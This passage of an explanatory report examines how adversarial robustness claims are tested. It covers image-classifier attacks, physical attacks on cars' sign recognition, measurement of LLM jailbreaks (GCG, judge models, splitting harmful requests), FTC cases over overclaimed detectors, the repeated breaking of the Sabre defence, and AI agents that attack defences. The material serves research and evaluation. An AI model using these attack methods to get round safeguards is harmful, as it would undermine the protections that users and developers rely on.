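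Bowman proposes that reports of a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much less capable than the best current models, and whether the test was designed to trick that model or a similar one. For the static labelled "lion", the model was AlexNet, a 2012 design. By 2018 the best model in Recht and colleagues' comparison was 26 points more accurate than AlexNet on ordinary photographs. The search had selected the static for its effect on AlexNet. Only a new test could show whether newer models resist static.

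Some researchers may stress a system's weaknesses to discourage harmful uses. Bowman thinks this can backfire. A company that sees its system working well has little reason to trust critics who call it useless, and may ignore them when they are right about its harms. People who underestimate today's systems will also be badly prepared for stronger ones.

### Test sets made of failures

When a test set contains only items that one model got wrong, scores on it can mostly measure how much other models resemble that one. Suppose a model answers 99% of easy questions correctly, and someone gives it 10,000 of them and publishes the 100 it got wrong as a test. If its errors are consistent, it scores 0% on the test. An equally good model that shares half of the errors scores 50%, and one whose errors are unrelated scores about 99%. Bowman adds that even a careful person could score 0% on a test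 like this, because qualified people disagree about some answers.

Fooling images are an extreme case because a search selects them to fool a particular network. AlexNet necessarily does badly on images selected to fool it, so its score on them doesn't measure its ability. Another network's score on the same images measures how often they also fool that network, which is called the transfer rate.

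Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert questions, also includes only questions that leading models failed to answer correctly before the test's release. The University of Sydney (2026) gives this selection as the reason first scores were so much lower than on other tests. In the test's paper of January 2025, the best model scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, which could use tools. Part of the low starting score came from the selection, so the rise can't be read simply as growth in knowledge.

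Kelly and colleagues at Google took the opposite approach in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a set of 544 questions that people find easy. They built it from questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Errors in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers.

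Neither score gives the failure rate on easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues started from known failures, so the rate on randomly chosen easy questions is probably lower. Requiring four correct tries out of four also lowers any score short of 100%. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all four tries right only 88.5% of the time. The drop to 86% therefore doesn't necessarily reflect a further weakness that single tries missed. It still matters for automating tasks with many steps, because one error can spoil the whole task. *Humanity's First Exam* distinguishes a model's ceiling, where one success in four tries is enough, from its floor, where all four must succeed. Researchers should state which of the two they report.

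### From classifiers to language models

Tests of image classifiers limit how much an attacker may change the picture, because the correct label depends on what it shows. Replacing a cat with a dog should change the label. But a language model's maker may want it never to explain how to build a bomb, whatever the prompt, so, as Rando and colleagues point out, there is no natural limit on how the attacker may change the input. Some researchers also let the attacker retrain the language model. This would be pointless with a classifier, because anyone can retrain one to give wrong labels.

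Success is also harder to define. Researchers often ask another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and some of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, even a useless one. A defence that filters answers much as the judge does can get a nearly perfect score and still let through everything the judge misses. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) gives another example. Some robustness tests count copying protected text as a failure, but some models copy such text even without an attack, so a low total score may reflect a design choice instead of a weakness under attack.

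The usual checks on an attack don't carry over to language models either. An attack that can change an image without limit must succeed against an image classifier, so if it fails, the test is faulty. Schwinn and colleagues note that automated attacks often fail even on undefended language models, so a failed attack doesn't show whether the model is robust or the test is faulty. Both papers cite a 2024 study to report that people still find better jailbreaks than automated methods do. By Bowman's rule, an author writing in late 2026 should check that claim against current methods before repeating it.

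Recht and colleagues' experiment is also hard to repeat with a language model. The model's training text may cover most of the public internet, and its maker rarely publishes a list of what was included, so outsiders can't be sure that a test question is new to the model. Companies also update their models without notice, so a result from March may not hold in June.

Rando and colleagues answer four opposing views:

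- **The field has finally taken up real security problems.** Small changes to pictures were always a stand-in, and researchers could define similar exercises for language models, such as jailbreaks of a fixed length. They chose realistic attackers instead. Rando and colleagues accept that showing a clear and immediate harm is useful even if nobody can measure it exactly. For scientific understanding, they prefer narrow problems with precise rules.
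- **Jailbreaks may be easier to prevent than image errors.** A classifier has to say "cat" at the right times, whereas a language model only has to avoid certain answers at all times. The reply is that a dangerous answer can take many forms, and an attacker can split one harmful request into several harmless ones.
- **Several layers of protection may make failures rare enough.** Rando and colleagues agree that such layers protect users, but object that secret and complicated systems are hard for outsiders to test.
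- **Newer models are harder to attack.** They grant that this may be true of typical attacks but see little improvement against the strongest ones.

Much of the argument in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* is that researchers can't measure progress reliably. If so, they also can't establish the title's claim that there has been none. The text makes the weaker claim that the work "may be failing to produce meaningful progress", and an author who cites the paper should use that wording.

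### Model sentences

The sentences on the left below go beyond the evidence, some by claiming too much for a system and others too little. Those on the right name the model, the date, the data and the attacker's budget, or say there was none. The last row is an invented example.

| Goes too far | Stays within the evidence |
|---|---|
| Images that fool one network fool them all. | In 2014, AlexNet gave the same label as GoogLeNet to 20.7% of 1,000 patterned images evolved for GoogLeNet, with no limit on the changes. Both networks had learned from the same ImageNet photographs. |
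| The best defended classifier gets 74% of attacked pictures right. | As of April 2026, the CIFAR-10 network by Bartoldson and colleagues labelled 73.71% of the 10,000 original test pictures correctly after AutoAttack at 8/255. This does not cover new pictures or other attacks. |
| Training on noise makes a classifier robust to noise. | In 2019, an Inception v3 network trained on noisy ImageNet pictures got 57% right at the strongest Gaussian noise setting of a standard test, and 10% on JPEG copies. Nobody designed the noise to fool it. |
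| AI can't tell static from a lion. | In 2014, a search with no limit on changes found static-like images for 45 of 1,000 ImageNet labels that AlexNet, a 2012 design, gave at least 99% confidence. This does not show how newer models respond. |
| The best AI models get one easy question in seven wrong. | In November 2026, the five best of 18 models got 96 to 98% of the 544 questions in *Humanity's First Exam* right on a single try, and averaged 86% when they had to be right every time. The questions came from earlier failures, and no attacker altered them during the test. |
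| Model M can't be jailbroken. | From 2 to 6 November 2026, testers made 200 listed requests for harmful instructions to version 3.1 of model M, with up to 50 messages per request and no access to its parameters. Two of three human raters judged the answer usable in four cases. |

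## From the laboratory to products in use

In 2017, two research groups drew opposite conclusions about whether adversarial examples matter in the physical world. One tested altered road signs and saw no need to worry. The other made a plastic turtle that a classifier labeled as a rifle, and called adversarial examples a practical concern for real-world systems. Neither group had tested a product on sale, and later tests on cars do not fully support either conclusion.

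### Stop signs and a turtle

A camera in a moving car records a sign from changing distances and angles, so an alteration that fools a network in one frame may fail in the next. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) tested this on YOLO, a detector, which finds objects in a scene as well as labelling them. They cropped 100 photographs of stop signs, altered each with three standard attacks, printed the results on A4 paper and photographed the prints from two distances. The table gives the share of prints in which YOLO detected a stop sign.

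| Printed sign | From 0.5 m | From 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| One gradient step | 57% | 29% |
| Many gradient steps | 29% | 27% |
| Search for a small change (L-BFGS) | 34% | 33% |

At 1.5 m the attacks did no measurable harm, but YOLO also missed 72% of the unaltered prints at that distance, so there were few detections left to prevent. At 0.5 m the multi-step attack cut detection by more than half. Greater distance didn't always make the attacks harmless. When the researchers altered other signs to fool a separate traffic-sign classifier, the one-step attack lowered YOLO's detection rate from 67% to 47% at 0.5 m, and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 m.

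Lu and colleagues also attached larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely missed the altered signs. It labelled one of them a sports ball in two frames and a stop sign in all the others, so a majority vote over recent frames would have labelled it correctly.

The study's weak point is its attack. The researchers designed each alteration for a single view and acknowledged that their method wasted effort on outputs unrelated to stop signs. They left open whether someone could make an example that works under most viewing conditions. They conclude that "we might not need to worry" in many real circumstances, a much more cautious claim than their title makes.

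Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, made examples that work from many angles. Their method, Expectation Over Transformation, looks for a change that succeeds on average over random views:

$$\max_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\Big[\log P\big(c \mid t(x')\big) - \lambda\, d\big(t(x'),\, t(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the colour pattern on an object's surface and $x'$ is the altered pattern. Each $t$ is a random view, with its own angle, distance, lighting, camera noise and printing error. $P$ is the classifier's confidence in the target label $c$, $d$ measures how different the two patterns look, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for visible change. For 3D objects, the program averaged over 40 views at each step.

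"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" reports a test of two altered 3D-printed objects, a turtle and a baseball, each photographed 100 times from different positions. Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. It labelled the altered turtle a rifle in 82 photographs, a turtle in two and something else in 16. It labelled the altered baseball an espresso in 59, a baseball in ten and something else in 31.

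Two objects are enough to prove that adversarial examples can survive a change of angle, but they are weaker evidence about distance, the factor Lu and colleagues had stressed. During the search, the farthest simulated camera position was only 1.2 times as far away as the nearest. Lu and colleagues' two distances differed by a factor of three, and a car's approach covers a much wider range. Athalye and colleagues also had full knowledge of the classifier, which only had to label one object and didn't control anything. Their experiment therefore doesn't support their statement that adversarial examples are conclusively "a practical concern in real-world systems".

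By December 2017, three of the four people who had seen no need to worry had found a stronger attack. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) reports that the attack fooled YOLO and a second detector, and that it also worked with physical objects, although it needed large changes.

### From a model to a car

A model turns an input into labels or scores. A deployed system also has sensors, software that prepares the input, often several other models and fixed rules, and something that acts on the result. An attacker has to get past all of these, usually without seeing any scores.

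Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, measured how much the rest of the driving system affects whether an attack succeeds. They filmed printed attack signs along a real road, recorded how often four detectors detected them at each distance, and made a simulated car miss the sign at the same rates. On average, the five attacks hid the sign from the detectors 5% to 71% of the time, but the simulated car never crossed the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour. The attacks failed at the distances where the car had to detect the sign in order to stop in time. At 30 miles per hour the car needs about 15 m to brake, and under one attack the detector still detected the sign 90.4% of the time between 15 and 20 m, after which the car's tracking software kept track of it.

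That zero applied only to attacks designed without considering the car. When Wang and colleagues redesigned them to account for the braking distance and the sizes at which an approaching camera sees a sign, the violation rate rose by around 70 percentage points. The simulation may also have made the car look safer than it was, because it dropped detections at random. A detector that randomly misses 60% of frames has only a 0.6% chance of missing ten in a row. Lu and colleagues had noticed that adversarial errors are quite consistent, unlike a detector's ordinary errors, which are random.

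Tests on real cars have given mixed results. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that printed signs consistently fooled a commercial sign-recognition system in real driving. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. They tried to hide stop signs and speed-limit signs with three published attacks, each built on two substitute models. They tested 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, with three drives for each.

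Two of the 30 combinations worked on every drive, both against stop-sign recognition in the same car, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests of transfer to other models. Three failures are weak evidence about a single combination, since an attack that works half the time will fail three times in a row one time in eight. But 28 such results are good evidence that the published rates don't apply to these cars. The researchers drove at 5 miles per hour on a sunny parking roof and judged success by the dashboard display, so the test didn't measure whether a car would brake.

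They also found that three of the four car models keep signs in memory. After detecting a sign for one second, these cars still had it in memory a minute later and cleared it only after passing its location. This makes it harder to hide a real sign, because the attack has to work at every moment of the approach, but easier to make a false sign appear, because the attack has to work only once. If an attack succeeds with 90% probability at each of ten independent moments, it will hide a real sign on 35% of approaches but will almost always make a false one appear.

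Wang and colleagues suggest that this memory may be a major reason for the low success rate. But it can't explain the differences between the cars, because the one model without it resisted every attack and the model that two attacks fooled has it.

The researchers also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That share counts every vehicle that five brands sold, although the researchers tested four models, and the results for one model may not hold for a brand's other models.

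### What real attackers do

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes four layers of defence that Facebook used against spam. The first looks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for behaviour that differs from that of normal users. Only the fourth examines the content of a post, and the image and text classifiers that researchers usually attack are mainly used there. A black-box attack that sends thousands of queries in a short time would first have to get past the check for automated activity. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible.

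A system with many parts can still be easy to fool. Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages. Two of the researchers went through 4,600 of these until they had found 100 possible adversarial examples. The most common tricks were restyling the company's name (25 pages), blurring its logo (23) and cropping (20). Sixteen pages left the name out. None of these tricks requires computing a gradient, and phishers have used similar ones for decades.

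The researchers write that they can't be certain how these pages were made without asking the attackers. Their sample also contains only pages that made the detector uncertain, so it would miss a well-optimised attack, which would make the detector confident that a page was harmless. The study is good evidence that simple tricks often work, but it doesn't establish the claim in its title that real attackers never compute gradients.

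The effort an attack takes is also hard to measure. Papers on black-box attacks often measure it by the number of queries. In a 2021 competition, contestants had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors, and four teams succeeded completely. The winners needed 320 queries and the fourth team 9,982, but the fourth team had probably automated the work. The two winners finished on day 42, partly because they were waiting to see how others did. The third-placed contestant, working alone, used 608 queries and finished on day 12. An author who calls an attack practical should therefore report the time and expertise it took as well as the number of queries.

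Few studies involve a real system. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from the leading security conferences of 2019 to 2021, and only 20% included experiments on a real system.

Later field evidence about attackers' methods is thin. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a study of software that detects network break-ins, says there is no concrete evidence that a real intruder has ever used gradients to avoid detection, but it cites earlier work led by Apruzzese for this and adds no new observation. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* points out that attackers could try random changes to a file and keep the best, which doesn't require gradients. Attackers may therefore be optimising their attacks even if none of them use gradients, so a seller can't cite the absence of gradient-based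 attacks as evidence that a product is safe.

### A text detector advertised at 98%

Buyers see advertisements for these products but rarely see studies like these. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose advertising is misleading or lacks evidence. Two of its cases concern classifiers. Both ended in settlements, so the facts below are the FTC's allegations.

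Workado sold a detector of AI-written text, mainly to marketing copywriters. It advertised that the detector could tell with 98.3% accuracy whether text came from a person or from an AI such as ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude or Bard, and that its training material included blog posts and Wikipedia entries. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, students in Norway, not Workado, had built and trained the model for an undergraduate thesis and released it publicly. They had trained it only on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT.

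The 98.3% came from the students' tests on academic text. The students had also published results for other text, where the best accuracy was 74.5% and the model detected only 53.2% of the AI-written text. Workado did no tests of its own on the kind of text its customers submitted.

The two lower figures measure different things. Accuracy counts all texts, including human texts that the model correctly identified. If both figures come from one test in which half the texts were AI-written, the model must have recognised about 96% of the human texts. The FTC's press release mislabels the 53% as the "accuracy rate" on general-purpose content.

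Accuracy also depends on the mix of texts. Suppose the same detector checks 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by AI. It catches 53 of those and wrongly flags about 38 of the 900 human essays. Its accuracy is about 91%, but about 40% of the essays it flags were written by humans. A teacher needs that last figure and can't work it out from the accuracy alone.

None of these results shows how the detector handles text rewritten to avoid detection. That omission matters because Workado also advertised a tool that turned AI text into "undetectable AI content".

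The order allows Workado to make claims about how well any product detects AI-generated or AI-altered content only if they are not misleading and the company already has "competent and reliable evidence" for them. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) explains that this evidence must be sufficient in quantity, quality and timeliness. The order doesn't set a minimum accuracy. Workado must keep the evidence and post a description of it on its website within a day of making a claim. With some exceptions, the order lasts 20 years. The FTC approved the final version by three votes to none.

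### A face recogniser that "cannot be fooled"

Face-recognition software may accept a photograph of a person in place of the person, so IntelliVision gave the software it sold a "liveness" test that worked with ordinary cameras. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision beefs up its face recognition tech with liveness detection* reported the company's announcement that the software would not recognise photos, images on screens or videos of a known face.

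The FTC alleged in 2024 that IntelliVision's testing was insufficient to support its "unqualified claim" that photos and videos could not fool the system. The company had also not tested how the feature performed across demographic groups. The FTC did not allege that anyone had fooled the system, whereas in Workado's case published results contradicted the advertised figure.

IntelliVision's other claims were easier to check. It advertised one of the highest accuracy rates on the market, but in NIST's tests its algorithms were not among the 100 that least often failed to match two pictures of the same person. It said it had trained the software on millions of faces. According to the FTC, it had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of those images.

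Bloomberg Government's *FTC Order Prohibits Facial Recognition Tech’s Unbacked Claims* (2024) reports that a proposed FTC order bars a company from making misleading statements about its facial recognition software's efficacy, its performance across genders, ethnicities and skin tones, and its ability to tell a live face from a picture. The company needs "competent and reliable testing" to claim that the software is free of bias. The order became final on 8 January 2025, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's summary, *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*.

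### Checking an advertised figure against its evidence

The two cases suggest five questions for a buyer or reviewer to ask. If the seller can't answer all of them, the figure may hold for a test but not for the product.

1. What is the figure a percentage of? A detector's accuracy, the share of AI text it catches and the share of its accusations that are right can be 91%, 53% and 58% for the same essays.
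2. Did the test use the kind of input that customers submit? Workado's figure came from academic text, and its customers submitted marketing copy.
3. Did someone test the product itself, in the version and with the settings on sale? Workado relied on results for the model inside its product. With the cars, results for models alone were a poor guide to the whole system.
4. Did anyone try to fool it, and how? Accuracy on ordinary text says nothing about rewritten text, and a test with printed photos says nothing about videos.
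5. Could any test support the wording? If a system rejects all of 1,000 randomly chosen photos, it may still accept up to about 0.3% of similar ones. No number of photos would justify "cannot be fooled".

An honest version of Workado's advertisement would have said: "The model behind this detector classified 98.3% of academic texts correctly in its developers' tests. On other text, its best accuracy was 74.5%, and it identified 53.2% of what AI had written. We have not tested it on marketing copy or on text rewritten to avoid detection."

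## Releasing the material and correcting the record

Workado's 98.3% claim was easy to challenge because the students behind its detector had also published their weaker results. People who check robustness claims often have much less published material to use. According to the 2019 checklist paper by Carlini and colleagues, Athalye and colleagues spent five times longer rebuilding the ICLR 2018 defences than attacking them. The rebuilding repeated work that the designers had already done.

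### What to release

| Material | Why a tester needs it |
|---|---|
| The exact trained model | Training again from the same recipe gives a different network, so a different result may prove nothing. |
| Code that runs the whole defence on one input | The tester can confirm that every part is working before attacking it. |
| Attack settings | Too few steps or the wrong loss can make a weak defence look strong. |
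| Random seeds | The tester can repeat the same run, then try other seeds to see whether the result depends on them. |
| The attacked inputs | Anyone can run the model on them without repeating the attack. |
| The inputs that did not fool the model | They are needed to work out the success rate, and they are where a better attack should start. |

An eight-page conference paper rarely has room for every detail of a defence, so Carlini and colleagues treat the source code as the defence's definitive description. They also ask for a one-line script that runs the full defence on a given input. Designers often don't write one because they mostly want to process a whole test set quickly, but someone new to the code needs a simple, correct version, even if it is slow.

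The attacked inputs are the easiest material to check. A tester measures how far each one is from the original, runs the model on it and reads off the label. Authors should save the exact pixel values, since JPEG compression or rounding to 256 brightness levels can remove the change that fooled the model. A thousand CIFAR-10 pictures stored as 32-bit numbers take up about 12 megabytes.

The inputs on which an attack failed are worth publishing too, because a second tester can then run a new attack on only those inputs, as AutoAttack does. Nguyen and colleagues' search for static-like images ended with 955 of 1,000 labels below 99% confidence. Publishing the highest-confidence image for each of those labels would show how close the search came and give a better search a starting point.

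Carlini and colleagues, borrowing from cryptography, allow a defence to keep a small secret if the secret is easy to replace and attackers can't extract it by querying the system. Fresh random numbers for each input meet both conditions. A fixed list of numbers added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can recover the list by subtracting the expected output from the real one.

### What conferences ask for

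NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has authors answer a checklist and print it with their paper. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for detecting adversarial examples, includes a recent copy. The checklist encourages authors to release code but lets them answer "No". Reviewers can't reject a paper simply because it has no code, unless code is central to the contribution, as with a new benchmark.

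Every paper with experiments must offer "some reasonable avenue for reproducibility". Authors may choose to provide code, detailed instructions, a trained model or access to a hosted one. Those who release code should give the exact command and software environment, and say which experiments their scripts leave out.

That leaves much to the authors' discretion. None of the 16 questions asks for the attacked inputs or a list of failures, although one asks whether failed experiments used extra computing power. Authors also grade their own papers, and in a robustness paper they could answer "Yes" to every question about reproducibility without releasing the network they tested.

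USENIX Security, a leading computer-security conference, set up a committee in 2020 to evaluate artifacts, which are the code, data and models that go with a paper. Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023) explain in *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* that the conference gave three badges in 2023. The first meant that the artifact was public, the second that it ran, and the third that it reproduced the paper's results. Taking part was optional, and only the third badge gave readers evidence about the paper's numbers.

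*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) criticises artifact evaluation at conferences of the Association for Computing Machinery on similar grounds. Authors can decline it without penalty, and at most venues it comes too late to affect acceptance. The badges for functional and reusable code certify that the code can produce results, but not that it produced the results in the paper.

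ICML, another large machine-learning conference, also accepts papers with incomplete material. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that people who tried to reproduce the conference's 2026 papers ran into missing artifacts. Conferences revise their rules often, so authors should read the current call for papers before planning a release.

### How often released code works

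Olszewski and colleagues looked for the code behind 744 papers that used machine learning, published at four leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022. They found it for 298. Of those 298 artifacts, 56% didn't run and 20% (about 8% of all the papers) gave results within 5% of the published ones.

Other studies have found similar problems. *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2025) covers four smaller conferences, and *From Runnable to Verifiable* (Chen, 2026) covers research that uses AI to confirm software vulnerabilities. The study closest to adversarial examples is *AutoAdvExBench*, for which Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tried to run the code of 211 papers on defences.

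| Study | Papers | Share with artifacts | Artifacts that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olszewski and colleagues, 2023 | 744 | 40% | 44% |
| Olszewski and colleagues, 2025 | 2,009 | 29% | 35% |
| Chen | 104 | 57% | 10 of the 18 tried |
| *AutoAdvExBench* | 211 | All, by selection | 22% |

Some of these failures reflect the testers' limited patience. In both of their studies, Olszewski and colleagues gave up on an artifact after an hour of debugging, and the *AutoAdvExBench* team gave up after a few hours. Most of the defences failed because of outdated software libraries or missing instructions, and *AutoAdvExBench* explicitly does not claim that those papers are wrong. Still, a reader who wants to check one claim will seldom spend more time than these researchers did.

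The authors could have removed many of the obstacles in minutes. In the 2023 study, 13% of the artifacts had a ReadMe file containing only a title. One program meant to demonstrate a performance gain printed only "DONE!". Just 17% of the artifacts included a trained model. The 2025 study found 56 dead links to code, more than half of them for work from the previous four years. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that 504 of 1,892 artifacts from recent security papers contained no source code.

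Artifact evaluation committees may help. At ACSAC, one of the smaller conferences, more than 90% of artifacts went through the committee, and those were more likely to run. But submission is voluntary, and authors with working code have more reason to submit. The 2023 study found no statistically significant rise in the share of papers with code after committees began, though it had only three years of data.

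Olszewski and colleagues point out that an error in the original program will carry over into any study that reruns it. A rerun could also confirm every number from an experiment that was the wrong one to run. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026) cites Arp and colleagues, who reviewed 30 security papers and judged that 60% relied on an inappropriate threat model.

### Recording a model that only its maker can run

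Researchers can't archive a model that runs only on a company's servers, so they have to record what it did. The record should include the exact model version (rather than the product name), the date of each query, the settings, every message sent (including standing instructions), the number of attempts and the full answers. If another model judged the answers, the record should also include that model's version, instructions and verdicts.

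A version number helps only while the company still offers that version. Schwinn and colleagues describe how Zou and colleagues designed jailbreaks on open models in 2023 and found that they also worked on large commercial ones. Companies soon updated some of their models to resist these prompts, but outsiders still can't tell whether the models became more robust or whether something else, such as a filter, now catches the prompts. A jailbreak's failure today doesn't refute last year's result, but the saved outputs may be the only evidence left for that result.

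Settings matter even when the model stays the same. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran GCG, an automatic jailbreak attack, on the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then changed one detail at a time.

| Change to the set-up | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 77% |
| Conversation formatted by a common library's default template | 85% |
| Character filter from a popular version of the attack | 78% |
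| Attack allowed to use characters beyond basic English text | 73% |
| Model's parameters stored at 8-bit precision | 71% |
| No system prompt (the standing instructions) | 47% |

Attack success differs by up to 14 points across the first five set-ups, none of which includes a defence. If a paper claims that a new defence cut attack success from 85% to 71% but doesn't describe the set-up, readers can't rule out that a change of template and precision caused the drop.

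The judge can distort results as well. Beyer and colleagues gave about 5.3 million answers to two widely used judge models and found measured success rates that differed by up to 25% for some attacks. Attacks that try many times benefit most from a judge's mistakes. If a judge misclassifies 1% of safe answers as harmful, an attacker who gets 100 safe answers has a 63% chance of at least one false success. Beyer and colleagues suggest using several judges and checking a small sample, such as 100 answers, by hand.

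Beyer and colleagues also found papers that tested only 40, 50 or 100 prompts from a larger set, often without explaining how they had chosen them. This saves the first group money but forces later groups to rerun every earlier method on their own selection. Beyer and colleagues concede that small samples let groups with little money try ideas quickly, and that a large effect will show up in 50 prompts. A group can keep these advantages and still publish its list of prompts.

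Schwinn and colleagues want companies to give researchers access to unchanging versions of their models for a guaranteed period, and they urge academics to work mainly with open models. They accept that people need to know how robust commercial products are. An author can test both kinds of model, using an open one for the result that others should be able to repeat and a hosted one to report how a product behaved on a given date.

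AI agents need a longer record because they keep memories, use tools and change files as they work. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) lists incomplete records of an agent's state among the limits on reproducing attacks.

### Sabre: a claim, a bug and three revisions

Sabre is a defence that filters each input before a network classifies it. Diallo and Patras published it at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a top security conference. They reported that it reduced the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255, from 29% to 11%. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) changed one line of their code and raised the attack success rate to 100%.

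The published results contained warning signs. Sabre kept about 92.66% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn every picture plain grey. On recordings of spoken commands, it was 83.57% accurate without an attack and 95.68% accurate under a 20-step PGD attack.

Sabre's evaluation code mistakenly applied BPDA, a workaround for operations without a usable gradient, to a filter that had one, and so replaced a good gradient with a poor one. When Carlini removed BPDA, accuracy on MNIST at a perturbation budget of 0.3 fell below 5%. Raising the number of attack steps from 7 to 100 brought it to 0%.

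The designers then revised the code three times, and Carlini broke each revision.

| Version | Main change | Carlini's attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | Removed BPDA | 0% |
| Second | Rounded the pixel values | Applied BPDA to the rounding | 0%, on a model that Carlini had trained |
| Third, late May 2024 | Rounded values inside the filter | Skipped the rounding while computing the attack | 0% |
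| Fourth, 4 June 2024 | Removed all rounding | Reversed the direction of each step | 4% |

The second version shows why the exact trained model matters. The designers hadn't released one for CIFAR-10, so Carlini trained a substitute. The designers replied that their fix was incomplete for CIFAR-10, where the defence needed different adjustments. They released a trained model with the third version, and Carlini broke it the same day.

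According to Carlini, the designers accepted that the first attack worked. They said rounding had always been part of Sabre and the paper had omitted it as an unimportant detail. After the third break, they removed the rounding and said this version matched the original experiments. These two statements can't both be true. The fourth version also reached 100% accuracy under the designers' own PGD attack, but the paper had reported 93%.

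Carlini prints the designers' reply to an early copy of the criticism. They attributed the higher accuracy under attack to the filter, which also removes noise from ordinary inputs. They called the argument about grey pictures "theoretically sound" but said it didn't guarantee that any attack would find such changes. They were right about the lack of a guarantee, but this means that the 92.66% measures performance against the attacks they ran, not Sabre's robustness. They also took "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the best of several standard attacks for each input, and left attacks designed against Sabre for future work.

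Most of this account comes from Carlini, the critic, but he prints each change to the code, so anyone with the matching version can test it.

Improving a defence after someone breaks it is ordinary research, but the result is a new defence that needs its own claim and tests. The designers should have kept the original code under a fixed version number, corrected the published figure and reported each revision separately.

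### Citing the corrected figure

Once a stronger attack has succeeded against a defence, later papers should cite the defence's accuracy under that attack. The Sabre paper compared its defence with ME-Net, which other researchers had broken in February 2020, two months after ME-Net's publication. Carlini writes that Sabre's designers knew this and didn't mention it. They replied that they had used ME-Net as a benchmark and hadn't meant to suggest that it was secure, but readers couldn't have known that from the comparison.

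The paper also understated the robustness of adversarial training, a sound competing defense. It reported about 30% accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.3, but Carlini puts the correct figure above 90%. The designers said they had trained with a 7-step attack instead of the 40-step attack used to get the higher figure. Even if that accounts for the gap, the comparison should have included the stronger published version.

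A citation should give both the original claim and the correction: "Sabre's designers reported an attack success rate of 11% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Carlini (2024) raised it to 100% at the same budget by correcting an error in the released code." An author who finds no later attack should give the date of the search. The 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues tells designers to try the attacks that defeated similar defences. Sabre, like ME-Net, alters its inputs before classifying them, so the attack that broke ME-Net was an obvious one to try on Sabre.

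### AI agents that test defences

*AutoAdvExBench* measures whether AI agents can do this kind of checking. It narrowed 612,495 papers to 211 on distinct defences with public code, and got 46 of those running. Some of the 46 had more than one implementation, which brought the total to 51. An agent receives the code, a budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered images. It succeeds if the classifier's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on clean ones.

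The best agent, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51 defences (21%). For 29 of the other 40, it never obtained a usable gradient. One agent invented a "gradient" that was just the sum of the pixel values. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions that this version doesn't have.

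Tidy code helped the agent a lot. The benchmark also includes 24 defences that researchers had rewritten as teaching exercises, and the agent broke 13 of them. An agent using the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18, though it did worse than the newer agent on the original research code. Clear code that runs on current software would therefore probably help agents as much as it helps people.

Running an agent cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so a first attempt on all 51 would cost less than $200. That excludes the human work of getting the code to run, a step that had already eliminated most of the 211 papers. An agent's success is easy to confirm by running the classifier on the altered images, but its failure is very weak evidence of robustness because the agent may never have reached a proper attack. *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, a companion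 website, publishes logs of the failed attempts too, so readers can see where each agent got stuck.

The models in this test date from early 2025 or before, so the 21% doesn't show what agents can do in late 2026.

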